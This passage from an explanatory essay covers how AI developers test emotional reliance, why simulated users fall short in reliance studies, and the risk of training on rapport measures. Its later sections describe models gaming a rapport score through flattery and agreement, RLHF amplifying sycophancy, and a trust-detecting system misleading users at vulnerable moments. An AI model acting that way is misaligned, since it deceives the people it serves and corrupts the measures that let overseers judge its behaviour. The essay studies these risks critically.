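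AI companies tend to test models' replies rather than people's decisions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of "emotional reliance", in which language models grade whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI chose the test conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 per cent for the August version to 97.6 per cent for the October version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18, and Anthropic also evaluates how its models handle requests that touch on users' wellbeing. Such tests can detect a chatbot that encourages dependence, but they don't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

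*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for emotional overreliance in users' chat histories. It defines overreliance by patterns in the conversation, such as use that becomes compulsive or exclusive, because no one can say how much emotional support from an AI is too much. The method suits companionship, where the crossed experiment would not work because there is no right or wrong advice to compare.

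### Simulated users

Having a language model play the user could save money, but a simulated user has no pulse, pupils or sweat glands, so it cannot supply bodily signals. Any heart rate the model generated, however plausible, would be a guess at how people's hearts respond, which is what the experiment is meant to measure.

Simulated users could supply chat logs and choices, but these do not match people's well. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models the trivia decisions from *Rel-A.I.* In their most careful test, the closest of the four models was off from human rates of reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. The human data came from only 50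 people, but Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 would have given an error of about 3.5 points.

Simulated users may also be too agreeable to replace people in a study of agreement. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated users excessively cooperative and more positive in their feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users are still good for finding faults in the software before real participants arrive.

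### Turning the measure into a training target

If a rapport measure passed every test, developers might train models to raise it. That training could then destroy the correlation with good joint decisions that made the measure valid. An AI can raise a rapport score by helping people see which answers to doubt, but it is easier to raise it by copying their wording, praising them and agreeing with them.

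*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens when developers train on human preferences. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are more common among a model's highest-scoring replies than among its replies in general. Suppose a user holds a false belief and a model could give 100 replies, 30 of which agree with the belief. If 6 of the 10 replies with the highest rapport scores agree, training the model to write replies like those ten would raise its rate of agreement from 30 to 60 per cent, even if nobody intended it.

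Users sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer also did not reliably penalise them. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and some users may want to defer to an AI.

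A live trust signal carries a similar risk, because a system that can detect when someone is least likely to question it could mislead them at those moments. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest telling users when an AI is modelling their trust.

The safest policy is to keep a rapport measure out of training and use it only to diagnose problems. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) likewise discourage people from treating their own test, *HumanAgencyBench*, as a score to maximise. It measures whether chatbots do things like correct misinformation and leave important decisions to users. Developers who want a training target could instead reward correct final decisions, in tests that include wrong advice. They would also need to repeat the crossed experiment after each major change to a model, because a value of $b_3$ estimated with the old model may not hold for the new one.
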